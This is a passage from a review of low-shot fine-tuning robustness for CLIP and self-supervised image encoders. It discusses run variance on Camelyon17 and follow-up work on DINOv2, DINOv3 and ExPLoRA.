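Only some of the CLIP results include a standard deviation, and it is computed from two runs. For LP-FT on 3,000 Camelyon17 patches, accuracy at the new hospital was 80.8 ± 6.6%. One run scored about 74% and the other about 87%, but their accuracies at the old hospitals were within 1.3 points of each other, so the developer couldn't have used ID validation to choose between them. WiSE-FT with CLIP varied much less, with OOD standard deviations of at most 0.6 points.

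Two runs give a very rough estimate of variation. They also seem to share the same training images, because Singh and colleagues describe one fixed subset for each size. If so, the spread between runs does not include the variation that comes from which images a team happens to label. The paper reports no standard deviations for ImageNet. These limitations do not cast doubt on the large differences, such as the 30 points between CLIP's two heads, but they do cast doubt on differences of a point or two between encoders.

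### Newer encoders

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the study with DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 (a newer encoder pre-trained on images and captions), though several papers cover parts of it.

On ImageNet, newer self-supervised encoders are far more robust than the ones in the 2023 study. In the 16-shot experiments of Wang and colleagues, a fully fine-tuned DINOv2 reached 59.9% on four shifted sets, whereas MSN with a new head and about 13 images per class had reached 25.6% on five. The methods and test sets differ, but hardly enough to explain a 34-point gap. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the next model in the series, reports gains over DINOv2 of about 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. Although that was not a low-shot test, it suggests that self-supervised encoders no longer need captions to do well on drawings. Their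 larger pre-training collections may well contain drawings too.

*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) also shows the danger of moving CLIP too far from its class names. It trained adapters for CLIP and DINOv2 on a few labelled images and varied how strongly the adapter changes the original features. With a strong adapter, CLIP often did worse than zero-shot CLIP, especially under distribution shift. DINOv2 was less affected. It has no text-based head, and its baseline classifier was already built from the labelled images.

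*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tests tissue-slide classifiers on more new hospitals than the 2023 study, which used only one. It trains on slides from an earlier collection, Camelyon16, with five random seeds, and tests on 324 Camelyon17 slides from medical centres not in Camelyon16. But its results can't be compared with those of Singh and colleagues, because it classifies whole slides instead of small patches and doesn't limit the number of labels.

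*ExPLoRA* (2024) takes up the experiment that Singh and colleagues couldn't run. It continues DINOv2's self-supervised pre-training on unlabelled images from the new field, then trains a linear probe or LoRA on the labelled ones. With both methods, this gave the best results in the paper's comparison on Camelyon17's validation hospital, which Singh and colleagues also used. The paper used the full labelled training set, so we still don't know how much such pre-training helps with only 3,000 labelled patches. Singh and colleagues have published their code and the exact low-shot subsets, so this would be fairly easy to test.
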